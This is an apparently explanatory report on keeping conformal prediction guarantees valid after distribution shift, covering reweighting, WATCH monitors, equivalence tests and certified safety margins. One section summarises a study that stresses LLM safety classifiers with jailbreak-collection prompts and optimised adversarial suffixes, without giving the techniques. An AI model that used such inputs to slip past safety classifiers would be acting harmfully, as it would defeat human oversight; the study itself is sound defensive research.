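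The aerofoil data had five input variables. With images, a flexible classifier might separate old images from new ones almost perfectly by irrelevant details, such as a speck of dirt on the lens, and the weights would become extreme. Random forests sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1 even on the aerofoil data, so Tibshirani and colleagues kept the probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. They also suggest estimating the ratio for a simpler variable that drives the change. The vehicle's engineers could compare the shares of city and motorway driving instead of the images, provided the images from each type of road have not changed.

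Errors in the ratios reduce coverage by a limited amount. Estimated ratios ŵ, scaled to average 1 over the old inputs, are the correct ratios for some slightly different new distribution. The total variation distance between that distribution and the real one is half the average of |ŵ − w| over the old inputs. Lei and Candès proved in 2021 that average coverage is therefore at least

1 − α − ½·E|ŵ − w|.

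Suppose the engineers estimate the motorway share at 40% when it is really 50%. Their city and motorway weights are then 0.667 and 4 instead of 0.556 and 5, and the bound allows coverage to fall by up to ten percentage points. The actual loss is likely to be smaller. If their threshold misses 2% of the time in the city and 22% on the motorway, the miss rate is 10% for the mix they assumed and 12% for the real one.

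Pournaderi's September paper extends this to the threshold actually obtained and shows that errors in the ratio matter only to the extent that they are related to the scores. In a simulation with logistic regression, the bound on lost coverage was between 2 and 6 percentage points, while the actual discrepancy was at most 0.5. A more flexible estimator had a discrepancy of 0.3 points, but its largest estimated ratio was 36, compared with a true maximum of 4. The safety margin then exceeded the 10% allowance, and the bound became infinite.

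The operator cannot determine the actual discrepancy from the old labelled data and the estimated ratios. It is safer to use a range for each ratio, taking the upper value for scores above a candidate threshold and the lower value for scores at or below it. If the true ratios lie within their ranges, the guarantee holds, but the bound is wider.

### Estimated weights can beat the true ones

Operators usually estimate the ratios from the old inputs they also use for calibration. Pournaderi's November paper proves that, when the model of the ratios is correctly specified, ratios estimated this way can make coverage less variable than the true ratios would.

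For example, suppose that 120 of the 1,000 old images happen to show motorways, instead of the expected 100. With the true weights, motorway scores make up 55% of the total weight, although they should make up half. Estimating the weights from these images corrects for this chance imbalance. The estimated weights are 0.5/0.12 = 4.17 for the motorway and 0.5/0.88 = 0.568 for the city, so each group gets exactly half.

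The benefit requires a good estimate of the new mix. In one simulation, the variance of coverage, multiplied by n, was 0.734 with the true ratios. With estimated ratios, it was 0.714 when there were four new inputs for every calibration example, and 0.812 when there was only one new input for every four calibration examples.

A safety margin has to account for this extra uncertainty. Engineers can find the margin with the bootstrap, which draws many artificial data sets from the real one and measures how much the results vary. They have to re-estimate the weights for each one. In a simulation with 2,000 calibration examples, 500 new inputs and a target failure rate of 10%, the margin failed 10.2% of the time when Pournaderi re-estimated the weights and 16.8% when the weights stayed fixed. These are large-sample results, so they don't give an exact guarantee for a small calibration set.

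### Doubly robust methods

The engineers can also supplement the ratios with a model m(x) that predicts the probability of a miss for each image at a given threshold. Doubly robust methods average these predictions over the new images, then correct the result by adding the weighted average, over the old data, of the actual misses minus the predicted ones. This correction averages zero if the predictions are right, whatever the weights, and removes any error in the predictions if the weights are right.

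When the model and the weights are both somewhat wrong, the error in the doubly robust estimate depends on the product of their errors. Suppose the true miss rates are 2% in the city and 18% on the motorway, and half the new route is motorway, so its overall miss rate is 10%. The model predicts 2% and 14%, and the weights again imply a motorway share of 40%. The model alone gives a miss rate of 8%, and weighting alone gives 8.4%. The doubly robust estimate adds a correction of 0.1 × 4 × 4% = 1.6% to the model's 8%, giving 9.6%.

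These methods can also use the old data more efficiently. In one of Pournaderi's examples, with four new inputs per calibration example, the lowest achievable variance at the 90% level was 0.425, versus 0.545 when weighting by the true ratios. In another example, almost no reduction was possible. The methods' guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, whereas weighting by known ratios guarantees average coverage at any sample size. The methods assume covariate shift, so having two models doesn't protect against a tilted camera.

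### Checking for covariate shift with a few labels

A few fresh labels can be used to test whether the relation between image and distance is unchanged. If the shift is a pure covariate shift and the ratios are right, the weighted old scores and the new scores have the same distribution. The diagnostic in Pournaderi's November paper measures the largest gap between the two distributions across all possible thresholds. A gap too large to be chance means that the ratios are wrong or the relation has changed, but the diagnostic doesn't show which.

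The test can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. If the network used to overestimate distances and now underestimates them by the same amounts, the absolute errors are identical. This is harmless for the threshold, because coverage depends only on the scores.

Small samples are a bigger limitation. With 50 fresh labels, the vehicle's engineers could reject covariate shift at the usual 5% level only if the gap reached roughly 20 percentage points. With 200 labels, the gap would still have to reach about 12 points, and the engineers could already set an ordinary new threshold from those labels alone.

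The engineers can use scarce labels more directly by treating the weighted threshold as a proposal. They fix it at 1.4 metres, or somewhat higher to leave room for error, and check it on fresh measurements as they would check an old threshold after an alarm. A mistake in the weights could make the threshold fail this check, but any resulting certificate is still valid because it doesn't depend on the ratios or on covariate shift.

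## How well has recalibration without new labels worked?

Reweighting needs no new distance measurements, but it is valid only after a covariate shift, in which the mix of images changes but the relationship between images and distances does not. Images alone can show that the mix has changed, but not that the relationship has stayed the same.

### Two worlds with identical images

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove this limit for classifiers that return a set of possible labels, such as "pedestrian or post". They require 90% coverage within every class, so the set must contain "pedestrian" for at least 90% of pedestrians and "post" for at least 90% of posts. A classifier can always achieve this by returning every label, just as an infinite error bound is always valid for the vehicle, so a useful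 method must also keep the sets small.

The proof compares two worlds with the same old labelled data and the same new images. Suppose that after a change, 10% of images show a dim upright shape and another 10% show a pedestrian in clear view. The dim shapes are all posts in one world and all pedestrians in the other. If they are pedestrians, they make up half of all pedestrians, so a method with 90% coverage of pedestrians has to include "pedestrian" for at least 80% of the dim shapes. The method receives the same data in both worlds, so it returns the same sets when the shapes are posts. It then adds a wrong "pedestrian" label to at least 8% of all images, and the vehicle brakes for posts. Collecting more images doesn't help, because both worlds produce the same ones.

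This result assumes that the relation between image and label may have changed in any way. It doesn't contradict the guarantees for covariate shift and label shift, because those guarantees assume that most such changes haven't occurred.

Han and colleagues also measured how well old thresholds maintain coverage after real changes, with a target of 90%. For a model that recognises human actions, average coverage was 92.4% from a new camera angle but 50.1% on another data set recorded with different sensors, where the worst class had no coverage. Setting a separate old threshold for each class didn't help on that data set, but on corrupted photographs of 100 kinds of object it raised coverage of the worst class from 38.7% to 66.9%. When the data changed from sketches to photographs, separate thresholds helped the worst class but lowered average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes from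 86.9% to 78.0%, and the prediction sets nearly tripled in size. The old thresholds alone gave no way to predict which outcome would occur.

### Recalibrating from the model's confidence

Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) made an early attempt to recalibrate without labels in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*. They accepted that no general guarantee was possible and looked for a method that would work on the changes that occur in practice. They started from image classifiers calibrated for 90% coverage on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object, coverage fell to 64% for one common type of prediction set and 38% for another.

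The method uses the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its top label. For a tolerated miss rate of 10%, it finds the confidence level that 10% of the new images fall below. If only 4% of the old images fall below that level, the method recalibrates on the old labelled images with a tolerated miss rate of 4% instead of 10%, which makes the sets larger. It also estimates a second rate from the high-confidence end and uses the smaller of the two.

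The confidence method nearly closed the coverage gap on several natural changes, including changes in which animal breeds appeared. Yilmaz and Heckel also compared it with likelihood-ratio weighting on infographic images. Weighting did better when the old data included examples from all the image styles, including infographics, but the confidence method did slightly better when the old data contained only photographs.

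The proof covers only an artificial model with two features, one that always predicts the label and one whose correlation with the label changes. The method works only if confidence falls as errors become more common. If a camera tilts, a network could get every distance estimate wrong and stay as confident as before, and the method would then hardly change the threshold.

### WATCH: one monitor starts the correction, another tests it

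Prinster and colleagues built WATCH to combine the alarm, the reweighting and a test of the reweighting in one system. It runs two evidence processes side by side:

1. An input monitor looks only at the inputs and scores each by its distance from its nearest neighbour. Meanwhile, an error monitor tracks the prediction errors in the ordinary way, with equal weights.
2. When the input monitor's evidence passes a set level, WATCH freezes the calibration set and trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. It updates this classifier with each new input.
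3. The classifier supplies estimated likelihood ratios, which WATCH uses to reweight both the prediction intervals and the error monitor.
4. For each new measurement, the error monitor computes the weighted share of scores that are larger than the new one. If the ratios are right and the relation between input and answer is unchanged, these shares are uniform between 0 and 1, and bets against this can't expect a profit. Growing capital is therefore evidence that the correction has failed.

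An infinite interval always contains the true value, so a correction that produced only infinite intervals could look successful. In such cases, WATCH shifts the computed share so that the error monitor raises an alarm sooner.

The main experiment used 33,005 records from the US Medical Expenditure Panel Survey. Prinster and colleagues trained a neural network on a third of the records, calibrated it on another third and tested it on a sequence of 3,000 points. After the first 500 points, they sampled mostly younger, better-educated patients. Averaged over 200 random seeds, coverage without weights rose above the 90% target, but the ordinary monitor still raised an alarm. WATCH kept coverage near 90%, made the intervals narrower and avoided the alarm. Tests on bike rentals and superconducting materials gave similar results.

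These results show that reweighting can remove unnecessary width and alarms, but not that it can restore lost coverage, because the shift never pushed coverage below its target.

The image experiments included harmful changes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the researchers changed the brightness of some images. When they slightly changed fewer than half of them, the ordinary monitor raised an alarm and WATCH did not. When they made a stronger change to 60%, WATCH's evidence grew but stayed below the alarm level. WATCH raised an alarm when they made the strongest change to 70%.

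Across many types of corruption, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary monitor. Under the most severe corruption of photographs, its average delay was 130 images, compared with 170 for the ordinary monitor. The researchers mixed some corrupted images into WATCH's validation data to improve the weights, so the experiments didn't rely on old data alone. They reported alarms for these experiments, but not the coverage of the corrected prediction sets.

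### Diagnosing the type of shift

The two monitors together suggest what kind of change occurred:

| Input monitor | Error monitor after any reweighting | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | Covariate shift that the weights can correct |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift |

On the medical data, the monitors' average behaviour matched this table for one artificial shift of each kind.

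A real change can be of both kinds at once. The camera tilt is an example, and it would probably set off both monitors. Engineers using the table would then suspect an extreme covariate shift and might spend days improving weights that can't correct the problem.

Poor weights can also produce this pattern. In one synthetic example, no straight line could separate the old inputs from the new ones, so logistic regression estimated the ratios badly and WATCH raised an alarm. When a neural network estimated the ratios instead, WATCH adapted to the same shift without raising an alarm. Two alarms therefore show that the correction has failed, but they don't identify the cause. Diagnosing concept shift is also uncertain, because the input monitor may have missed a change in the inputs.

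The error monitor needs the true answer for every measurement, so only the reweighting works without labels. After artificial concept shifts in the three tabular data sets, WATCH needed on average 116, 190 and 173 labelled examples to raise an alarm. By then the vehicle would have enough new distances to set an ordinary 90% threshold, provided they all came from after the change. Reweighting is most useful before those labels arrive, when the error monitor can't yet check it.

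The error monitor was still much faster than a method that tests the miss rate directly, which took 537, 603 and 803 examples under the same limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Most of the advantage disappeared when both methods only had to keep false alarms rare on average. WATCH then took 102, 156 and 143 examples, and the direct method took 111, 154 and 193.

### The condition that WATCH's theorem lacked

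WATCH's false-alarm limit requires the weighted shares to be both uniform and independent. The first four versions of the paper stated that correct weights ensure this for any distribution. After using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, Prinster and colleagues later found this was wrong and published a counterexample.

The counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are independent fair coin flips. If they match, the third is another fair flip; if they differ, it repeats the second. Each weighted share is uniform on its own, but the second gives information about the third. A gambler who bets only when the second share is below one half can expect a profit of 8.3% on that bet, even though the weights are exactly right. Large winnings would therefore no longer be reliable evidence that the correction had failed.

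The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency, which allows each observation to depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. Independent measurements satisfy this condition even when their distribution shifts, so the correction doesn't affect the paper's experiments. Consecutive video frames violate it because the next error resembles the latest one more than earlier ones. The vehicle therefore needs measurements from separate occasions for this monitor too.

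The practical version of WATCH has another gap, because it compares every new score with the same frozen calibration set. If that set has unusually small errors, every later score tends to rank too high, so the shares aren't independent. Strictly, the theorem applies only to the first measurement after the freeze. Using a new calibration set for each measurement would solve this but take far too much data. The alternative is to assume that the frozen set is large enough to match the true score distribution, so an alarm could also mean that the set was too small.

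### How estimated weights can collapse

WATCH worked well with estimated ratios, but a study of safety classifiers, which judge whether a prompt to a language model is harmful, shows how such estimates can fail unnoticed. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested two small text models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two language models, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (9 billion).

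The alarm tests covered five kinds of change, including paraphrased prompts, prompts from public jailbreak collections and text suffixes optimised to fool a classifier. They used 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800 runs. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed prompts. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with the first scores in the stream.

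Every run produced an alarm. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change produced none. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. However, most of the changed prompts were harmful, so the monitor may mainly have detected the arrival of harmful prompts rather than a loss of accuracy. When Leong tested DeBERTa on a more varied mix of harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. In a combined system, each of those false alarms would start an unnecessary correction.

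Leong evaluated the correction separately from the alarm, on three of the five changes. The study therefore doesn't show how well they work as one system, in which only about 40 changed prompts would typically be available when reweighting began. The table gives the results for paraphrased prompts, with 300 calibration examples and a target coverage of 90%:

| Classifier | Coverage before | Coverage after | With reweighting | Effective sample size |
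|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% | 300 |
| Llama Guard | 89% | 17.5% | 19% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% | 300 |

The correction did almost nothing for three of the four classifiers. It gave every old prompt the same weight, which is why the effective sample size was a seemingly ideal 300 out of 300.

The weights came from a logistic regression that separated old prompts from new ones using each safety classifier's internal representation of a prompt, which has 768 to 4,096 numbers. When each representation has more numbers than there are prompts, a linear model can usually separate any two groups of prompts perfectly, even random ones. It then gives every old prompt almost no chance of being new, so every weight is close to zero. For stability, Leong clipped the weights to between 0.1 and 10. This raised all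 of them to exactly 0.1, and because they were equal, the weighting had no effect.

To test this explanation, Leong split unchanged prompts at random into "old" and "new" groups. For Text-Moderation, the logistic regression classified 94% of its training examples correctly but did little better than chance on held-out ones. About 30% of the weights still ended up at the lower limit. DeBERTa's weights didn't collapse in this test, which didn't include the two large models.

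Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions prevented perfect separation. On the prompts from jailbreak collections, coverage rose by 33 percentage points to 88.5% for Llama Guard and by 20.5 points to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both models' weights collapsed at 128. Leong didn't measure the gain on the other types of change, and an operator without labels could not have directly checked that 32 was a good choice.

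These gains are weak evidence that the weights were right. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the changed prompts were harmful, so the old data contained no scores for harmful prompts. The weights may have raised coverage just by raising the threshold until more prediction sets contained both "harmful" and "harmless". Such a set is always correct but gives no information, and the study didn't measure how often it occurred.

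### A test on robot and ship trajectories

In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied reweighting to a task closer to control. They learned temporal-logic rules that classify trajectories, for example by whether a robot puts a block in a basket without crossing a boundary, or whether a vessel is behaving normally. They refined each rule with labelled trajectories from deployment, then set its threshold using weighted old data.

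They estimated a trajectory's weight by dividing its distance to the k-th nearest old trajectory by its distance to the k-th nearest new one, then raising this ratio to the power of the number of dimensions. A trajectory close to many new ones and few old ones gets a large weight. The exponent makes the weight very sensitive to the ratio in high dimensions. A ratio of 1.1 gives a weight of about 21 in 32 dimensions and more than 10³¹ in 768. Wang and colleagues also clip their weights.

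On both data sets, weighted and ordinary calibration gave nearly the same combinations of coverage and set size. Wang and colleagues suggest that refining the rules had already aligned the old and new scores. If so, most of the benefit came from labelled deployment data, and the experiment provides little evidence that correction without labels works.

### Checks before relying on the corrected threshold

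A very low or very high effective sample size can indicate a problem. At 32 dimensions, Llama Guard's was about 20, fewer than the 29 examples needed to certify a 10% miss rate even with ordinary data. A value near the maximum is suspicious if an input monitor has just detected a large change. Wang and colleagues stop refining their rules when the effective sample size stops changing, but collapsed weights would also keep it constant.

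The engineers should also count how many weights are at a clipping limit. When Leong tested DeBERTa on the optimised suffixes, 92.7% of the weights were at the lower limit, even though the effective sample size of 206 looked reasonable. Reweighting raised coverage by only two percentage points.

Clipping can also hide an extreme shift. In the earlier fog example, the single foggy image has a correct weight of 200, and the effective sample size is about 25. If the engineers cap weights at 10, the effective sample size rises to nearly 900, but fog carries only about 1% of the total weight instead of 20%. The threshold then looks well supported because fog, which caused the problem, has little effect on it.

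Two further checks need no labels. First, the engineers can use held-out images to test the classifier that estimates the ratios. If it separates its training images perfectly but does no better than chance on the held-out ones, its weights are mostly noise. If it separates both sets perfectly, the old and new images may overlap too little for reweighting to work well. Second, the engineers can check whether simple features, such as the share of dark images, match between the reweighted old data and the new data. On the night route, correct weights raise the dark share of the old data from a fifth to four fifths, whereas collapsed weights leave it at a fifth.

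None of these checks can detect a change in the relation between image and distance, so the engineers still have to check the corrected threshold with a small labelled audit. A few examples are enough to reveal a severe failure. At Llama Guard's 19% coverage on paraphrased prompts, an audit of ten examples would find about eight misses on average. Confirming that coverage is at least 90% takes the larger samples described earlier.

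The engineers can also use some of these labels to train an audit model like that of Zhou and colleagues. This doesn't require the original training data, which an operator who bought the model may not have.

A guarantee for every class requires many more labelled examples. For a classifier with 60 classes, Han and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing 90% coverage in all classes with 95% confidence takes at least 74 labelled examples of each class. With fewer, the audit cannot make every threshold finite. That is 4,440 examples in total, and more if some classes are rare and the operator has to label examples as they arrive.

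## How can a system tell that the change has ended?

The engineers' fresh labels have to come from a distribution that will last, whether they use them to calibrate a new threshold or audit a reweighted one. An alarm shows that the data changed, but it doesn't show whether the change has ended.

### Return, settle or keep moving

After a change, the data may return to the old distribution, as when snow melts. They may settle into a new one, as when a knock leaves the camera tilted at a fixed angle. Or the distribution may keep changing, for example if the camera's mount is loose and sags a little further every day.

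If the old distribution has returned, the engineers can reinstate the threshold of 0.8 metres and everything else they derived from the 1,000 old measurements. If the data have settled in a new distribution, the old threshold stays suspended and the engineers can set a new one from fresh measurements. If the data are still moving, they can do neither. A threshold calibrated while the camera is sagging is out of date by the time it is ready, so the vehicle has to stay in its fallback or rely on the weaker guarantees that are still possible under continuing drift.

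*Detection and Estimation of Multiple Transient Changes* (Baron and Malov, 2021) treats the return to the old distribution as a second change to detect. One example is the price of electricity, which may spike for a few hours or days and then go back to normal. The procedure runs a CUSUM detector on the ratio of the new density to the old one. After an alarm, it starts a second CUSUM on the inverted ratio and declares a "readjustment" when the second CUSUM crosses its own threshold. The two thresholds limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm and of ever declaring a false return, however many changes the series contains.

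For a series of 10,000 measurements and a 5% limit on false returns, a threshold of 12.2 on the logarithmic scale is enough. If the two distributions are normal and one standard deviation apart, each measurement after a return adds 0.5 to the statistic on average, so the procedure detects the return after about 24 measurements.

The procedure is this fast because it is given both distributions and assumes there is no third. Suppose the snow melts but its weight has tilted the camera slightly. The errors may then look more like the old ones than like the snow errors, and the procedure wrongly signals that the old distribution has returned. Baron and Malov also give a version for unknown distributions, but its limit on false alarms holds only approximately, and only for long series.

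### What a quiet monitor shows

An ordinary monitor's evidence of a change can stop growing while the change persists, so the engineers can't reliably tell that the change has ended by leaving the monitor running and waiting for this to happen. The monitor ranks each new score against a set of scores, and scores from after the change soon make up much of that set. In one run by Vovk and colleagues, the evidence grew for roughly 900 red wines and then stopped growing, although the white wines had not come back, because red wine had become "a new normal".

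As described earlier, a monitor's capital also shrinks while nothing changes. After a million unchanged measurements, the betting rule in that study typically had 10⁻¹⁷²⁰ of its starting capital left. At that rate, about 10⁻¹⁷ would be left after 10,000. In the earlier example, 13 scores at the 95th percentile were enough to raise an alarm from a capital of 1. From 10⁻¹⁷, an alarm would take about 120 such scores.

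Restarting the monitor restores its capital but leaves it with very little data. Suppose the miss rate has doubled to 20%, and the engineers use 20 fresh measurements to test the hypothesis that it is still 10%. They need at least five misses to reject the hypothesis at the usual 5% level, and they will see that many only 37% of the time, so the test will usually fail to detect the increase.

This mistake is well known in other fields. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, reminds biologists that an ordinary significance test can only provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, never for it.

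### Assuming that the miss rate is still too high

The remedy is to reverse the hypothesis. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard method to psychologists, which is to choose in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then test the hypothesis that the real difference is at least that large. For the braking controller, only a higher miss rate matters, so the engineers assume that the rate is 10% or more and look for evidence against that.

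The system can't pass this test with the same 20 measurements, because certifying a 10% miss rate takes at least 29. Too little data therefore delays the return to normal operation, whereas it made the return easier with the quiet monitor.

The reversed test doesn't show which of the three outcomes has occurred. A vehicle that has moved to a sunnier route can pass it even though the old distribution has not returned, which is good enough for the controller. But the test does not remove the need for stability. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) makes this need explicit for language models that act on some of their answers and hold back others. For each possible threshold, it bets against the hypothesis that acting at that threshold is unsafe, and it restarts the bets in every new epoch, or stretch of the data stream. Its theorem against false certificates requires any threshold that becomes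 safe to stay safe for the rest of the epoch.

### Has the old distribution come back?

Suppose the snow has melted and the vehicle has collected 1,000 fresh scores. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far a sample of n independent scores can be from the distribution that produced it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the sample at or below any given value is within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

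of the true probability, for every value at once. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.043.

If 100 of the 1,000 fresh errors exceed 0.8 metres, the true miss rate could therefore be as high as 14.3%. To conclude that it is at most 10%, the engineers would need to see no more than 57 misses. A threshold with the intended miss rate of 10% would almost never produce so few.

Comparing the new scores with the old ones is even less precise, because the old sample has its own error. To have 95% confidence that both samples are close to their distributions, we split the 5% chance of error equally between them, which widens each limit to 0.047. Even if the two samples matched perfectly, their distributions could still differ by up to 0.094 at some score.

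Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, study the gap between two samples directly. Their result for equal samples of at least 458 implies that two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution will differ by more than 0.061 at most 5% of the time. A larger gap is therefore evidence that the old distribution has not returned. Like a monitor that raises no alarm, a smaller gap does not show that it has returned, and the engineers still have to add 0.094 to the observed gap to bound the real difference.

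The error of the fresh sample shrinks slowly as more data are collected. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 18,400 measurements, or 307 hours of driving at one measurement a minute. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) includes a local version of the inequality that gives a tighter limit on the error where the probability is close to 0 or 1. Near 90% coverage, this limit is about 0.6 times as wide as the standard one, or 0.026 for 1,000 scores.

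If the engineers only want to reuse the old threshold, they don't need the whole distribution. They can count how many fresh errors exceed 0.8 metres, as they would after a suspected false alarm. If 100 of 1,000 do, the upper limit on the miss rate is 11.7% instead of 14.3%, and they can certify a miss rate of 10% with up to 84 misses. The 14.3% limit is higher because it covers every threshold at once, which is useful if they want to choose a threshold after looking at the data. They could then use the 943rd smallest fresh error as the threshold, compared with the 916th if they had fixed the rank beforehand.

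Data can put an upper limit on the gap between the old and new distributions, but no sample can show that the gap is zero. To reuse the old measurements in full, the engineers also need another reason to believe that the old distribution has returned, such as a mechanic's report that the camera is back at its original angle.

### Certifying smaller margins during operation

Trakas and colleagues build the reversed test into the controller described earlier, which starts with a large safety margin and moves to smaller ones. The controller needs no calibration set because all the evidence comes from its own operation.

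The controller uses a barrier function, whose value is at least zero when the system is safe. For a robot, the value might be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the distance needed to brake. At each step, the controller predicts the next value, subtracts the margin, and permits only commands for which the result stays above a set fraction of the current value. After the step, it measures the loss, which is how far the true value fell below the prediction. If the loss is no larger than the margin, the safety condition held; otherwise, the step counts as an exceedance.

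The controller tests several candidate margins on the same losses. For each one, the hypothesis is that the probability of an exceedance is at least α at every step. The evidence against it starts at 1 and follows a simple rule with a gain λ:

- After a step without an exceedance, multiply the evidence by 1 + λα.
- After an exceedance, multiply it by 1 − λ(1 − α).

The controller certifies a margin when its evidence reaches 1/δ. In the worked example of Trakas and colleagues, α is 0.1, the gain is one half and δ is 0.05, so the evidence must reach 20. Each step without an exceedance multiplies the evidence by 1.05, and an exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. Since 1.05⁶² is just over 20, the controller can certify a margin after 62 steps without an exceedance.

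The largest gain that keeps the evidence from becoming negative is 1/(1 − α), or 1.11. With this gain, the test needs only 29 steps, the same minimum as a planned test with no misses. But a single exceedance then multiplies the evidence by zero, and it stays at zero even if every later step succeeds.

| Gain | Factor without exceedance | Factor after exceedance | Steps needed with none | Steps needed with one |
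|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 152 | 163 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 62 | 75 |
| 1.11 | 1.11 | 0 | 29 | never |

The evidence grows fastest at a gain of (α − q)/(α(1 − α)), where q is the true exceedance probability. For q = 5% this is 0.56, which gives the same bet described earlier for certifying a fixed threshold. Nobody knows q in advance, so Trakas and colleagues run several gains side by side, all below the maximum gain, and average the resulting evidence.

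The controller can test every margin at the full error probability δ, which would normally have to be divided among them, because a larger margin never has more exceedances than a smaller one and so always has at least as much evidence. If the controller wrongly certifies any margin, the evidence for the largest margin that is still too risky must also have reached 1/δ. The proof therefore only has to follow the evidence for that margin, even though which margin it is may change from step to step.

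The test also works on consecutive, correlated steps. Its hypothesis is about the risk at each step given everything that has happened so far, so the losses, unlike calibration scores, don't have to be independent or come from one distribution.

### Carrying a certificate into the present

The hypothesis is that the risk was at least α at every step of the test. Rejecting it shows only that the risk was below α at some step. The certificate doesn't identify the step or show that the risk is still below α.

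Trakas and colleagues illustrate this with simulated daily losses of a stock, using 0.05 for both α and δ. The test certified a margin of 2.3% on day 725, after 21 exceedances. The probability of a loss above 2.3% was below 5% on that day but later rose above 5% again.

To use a certificate for control, the method adds a buffer. The controller tolerates a risk of α₀ but tests for a smaller risk, α, so the buffer α₀ − α leaves room for the risk to rise. At every step, the controller calculates how much the risk could have increased since each moment of the test. It adds three terms: how far the system's state has moved since then, how much its command differs, and how much the disturbances may have changed. The controller uses a certified margin only if the largest of these totals is within the buffer. If no margin qualifies, it returns to the large one.

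A certificate can therefore expire without any new exceedance. In the main experiments, the distribution of the disturbances could change by up to 0.0005 per step, measured in total variation distance. If α₀ is 0.30 and α is 0.25, a simple allowance for this drift uses up the buffer of 0.05 after 100 steps, or 20 seconds in a task with five steps a second. The 100 steps are counted from the start of the test, not from certification, because the risk may have been low only at the first step. A certificate that expired because the robot moved to a different area can become usable again, but only if the robot returns soon enough, because the allowance for drift keeps growing.

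Because certificates expire, the controller starts a fresh set of tests every K steps, while unfinished ones continue. These tests do have to share δ. The r-th test gets

δ/(2.11 (r + 1) ln²(r + 1)),

and the shares add up to at most δ over an unlimited number of tests. With δ = 0.20, the first test needs evidence of about 10 and the tenth about 670. At a gain of 1.05 and α = 0.25, that raises the minimum from 10 steps without an exceedance to 28, so later certificates take longer to earn, but not prohibitively so.

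### What the navigation experiments found

Trakas and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot in a maze with walls and cones. Random disturbances moved it by up to a centimetre per step, and the large margin was also one centimetre. The controller had to keep the exceedance risk at or below 30% at every step, with at most a 20% chance of ever failing to do so during a run. The table gives averages over 200 runs, with α = 0.25 and new tests every 50 steps:

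| Method | Average margin, relative to the largest | Time to goal | Steps that violated the safety condition | Runs in which the risk ever exceeded 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin throughout | 100% | 54.4 s | 0.0% | 0% |
| Certified margins, simplest drift allowance | 97% | 54.4 s | 0.1% | 0% |
| Certified margins, tightest drift allowance | 52% | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |

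Quantile tracking adjusts the margin after every step and controls only the long-run frequency of exceedances. It was about as fast as the best certified version but broke the per-step limit in most runs. Adaptive conformal inference, another method of this kind, broke it in 99.5% of runs.

The gain depended almost entirely on how precisely the controller could calculate the possible rise in risk. The simplest allowance saved no time. The tightest roughly halved the margin, but it relied on detailed knowledge of the obstacles and on the disturbances being equally likely in every direction. Lowering α from 0.25 to 0.20 doubled the buffer but made certificates harder to obtain. As a result, the average margin fell from 97% to 82% with the simplest allowance but rose from 52% to 61% with the tightest.

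Trakas and colleagues also tested the controller when it underestimates the rise in risk, using one of the intermediate allowances and an α of 0.20. With half the correct allowance, the risk never exceeded 30%. With no allowance, it exceeded 30% in 5.5% of runs in the maze and 16% in a second task, a corridor lined with cones. When they made the disturbances change ten times as fast and used the correct allowance, the robot kept almost the full margin throughout, so under those conditions the method can guarantee safety only by giving up nearly all of its benefit.

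The 30% risk per step is the risk of an exceedance, not a collision, and every certified run with the correct allowance reached the goal without contact. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result. Its upper limit on the probability that the robot ever becomes unsafe reaches 100% just five steps (one second in the maze) after the first possible certificate.

### Giving a certificate an expiry date

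A fraud department faces the same problem over a longer period, because it may not learn which payments were fraudulent until weeks later. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that no certificate can cover current payments without some limit on unobserved change. The proof resembles the earlier argument about two worlds with identical images.

Deng therefore requires that

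upper bound on past risk + drift rate × average age of the evidence ≤ risk limit.

Suppose the vehicle's engineers have certified a miss rate of at most 8.9% from 100 measurements, taken one a minute, and the limit is 10%. If the miss rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points an hour, the certificate holds until the measurements are 11 hours old on average, about ten hours after the last one. If it can rise by a full point an hour, the certificate expires about a quarter of an hour after the last measurement. Deng's rule uses the average age because it certifies the average risk over the whole period. Trakas and colleagues must count from the oldest step because their certificate applies to a single unknown step.

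The assumed drift rate can have a large effect on how much a system can automate. On one set of online payments, with fraud limited to 2% of automatically approved payments, the system could handle 84.4% of payments automatically if it assumed no drift in the risk. This fell to 53.0% if it assumed the risk could rise by 1% of the limit each day, to 5.4% at 2.5% a day, and to zero at 5% a day. On a set of synthetic account applications, however, automation stayed above 99% even at an assumed rate of 10% of the limit per month, so no single rate works as a general trigger for a fallback.

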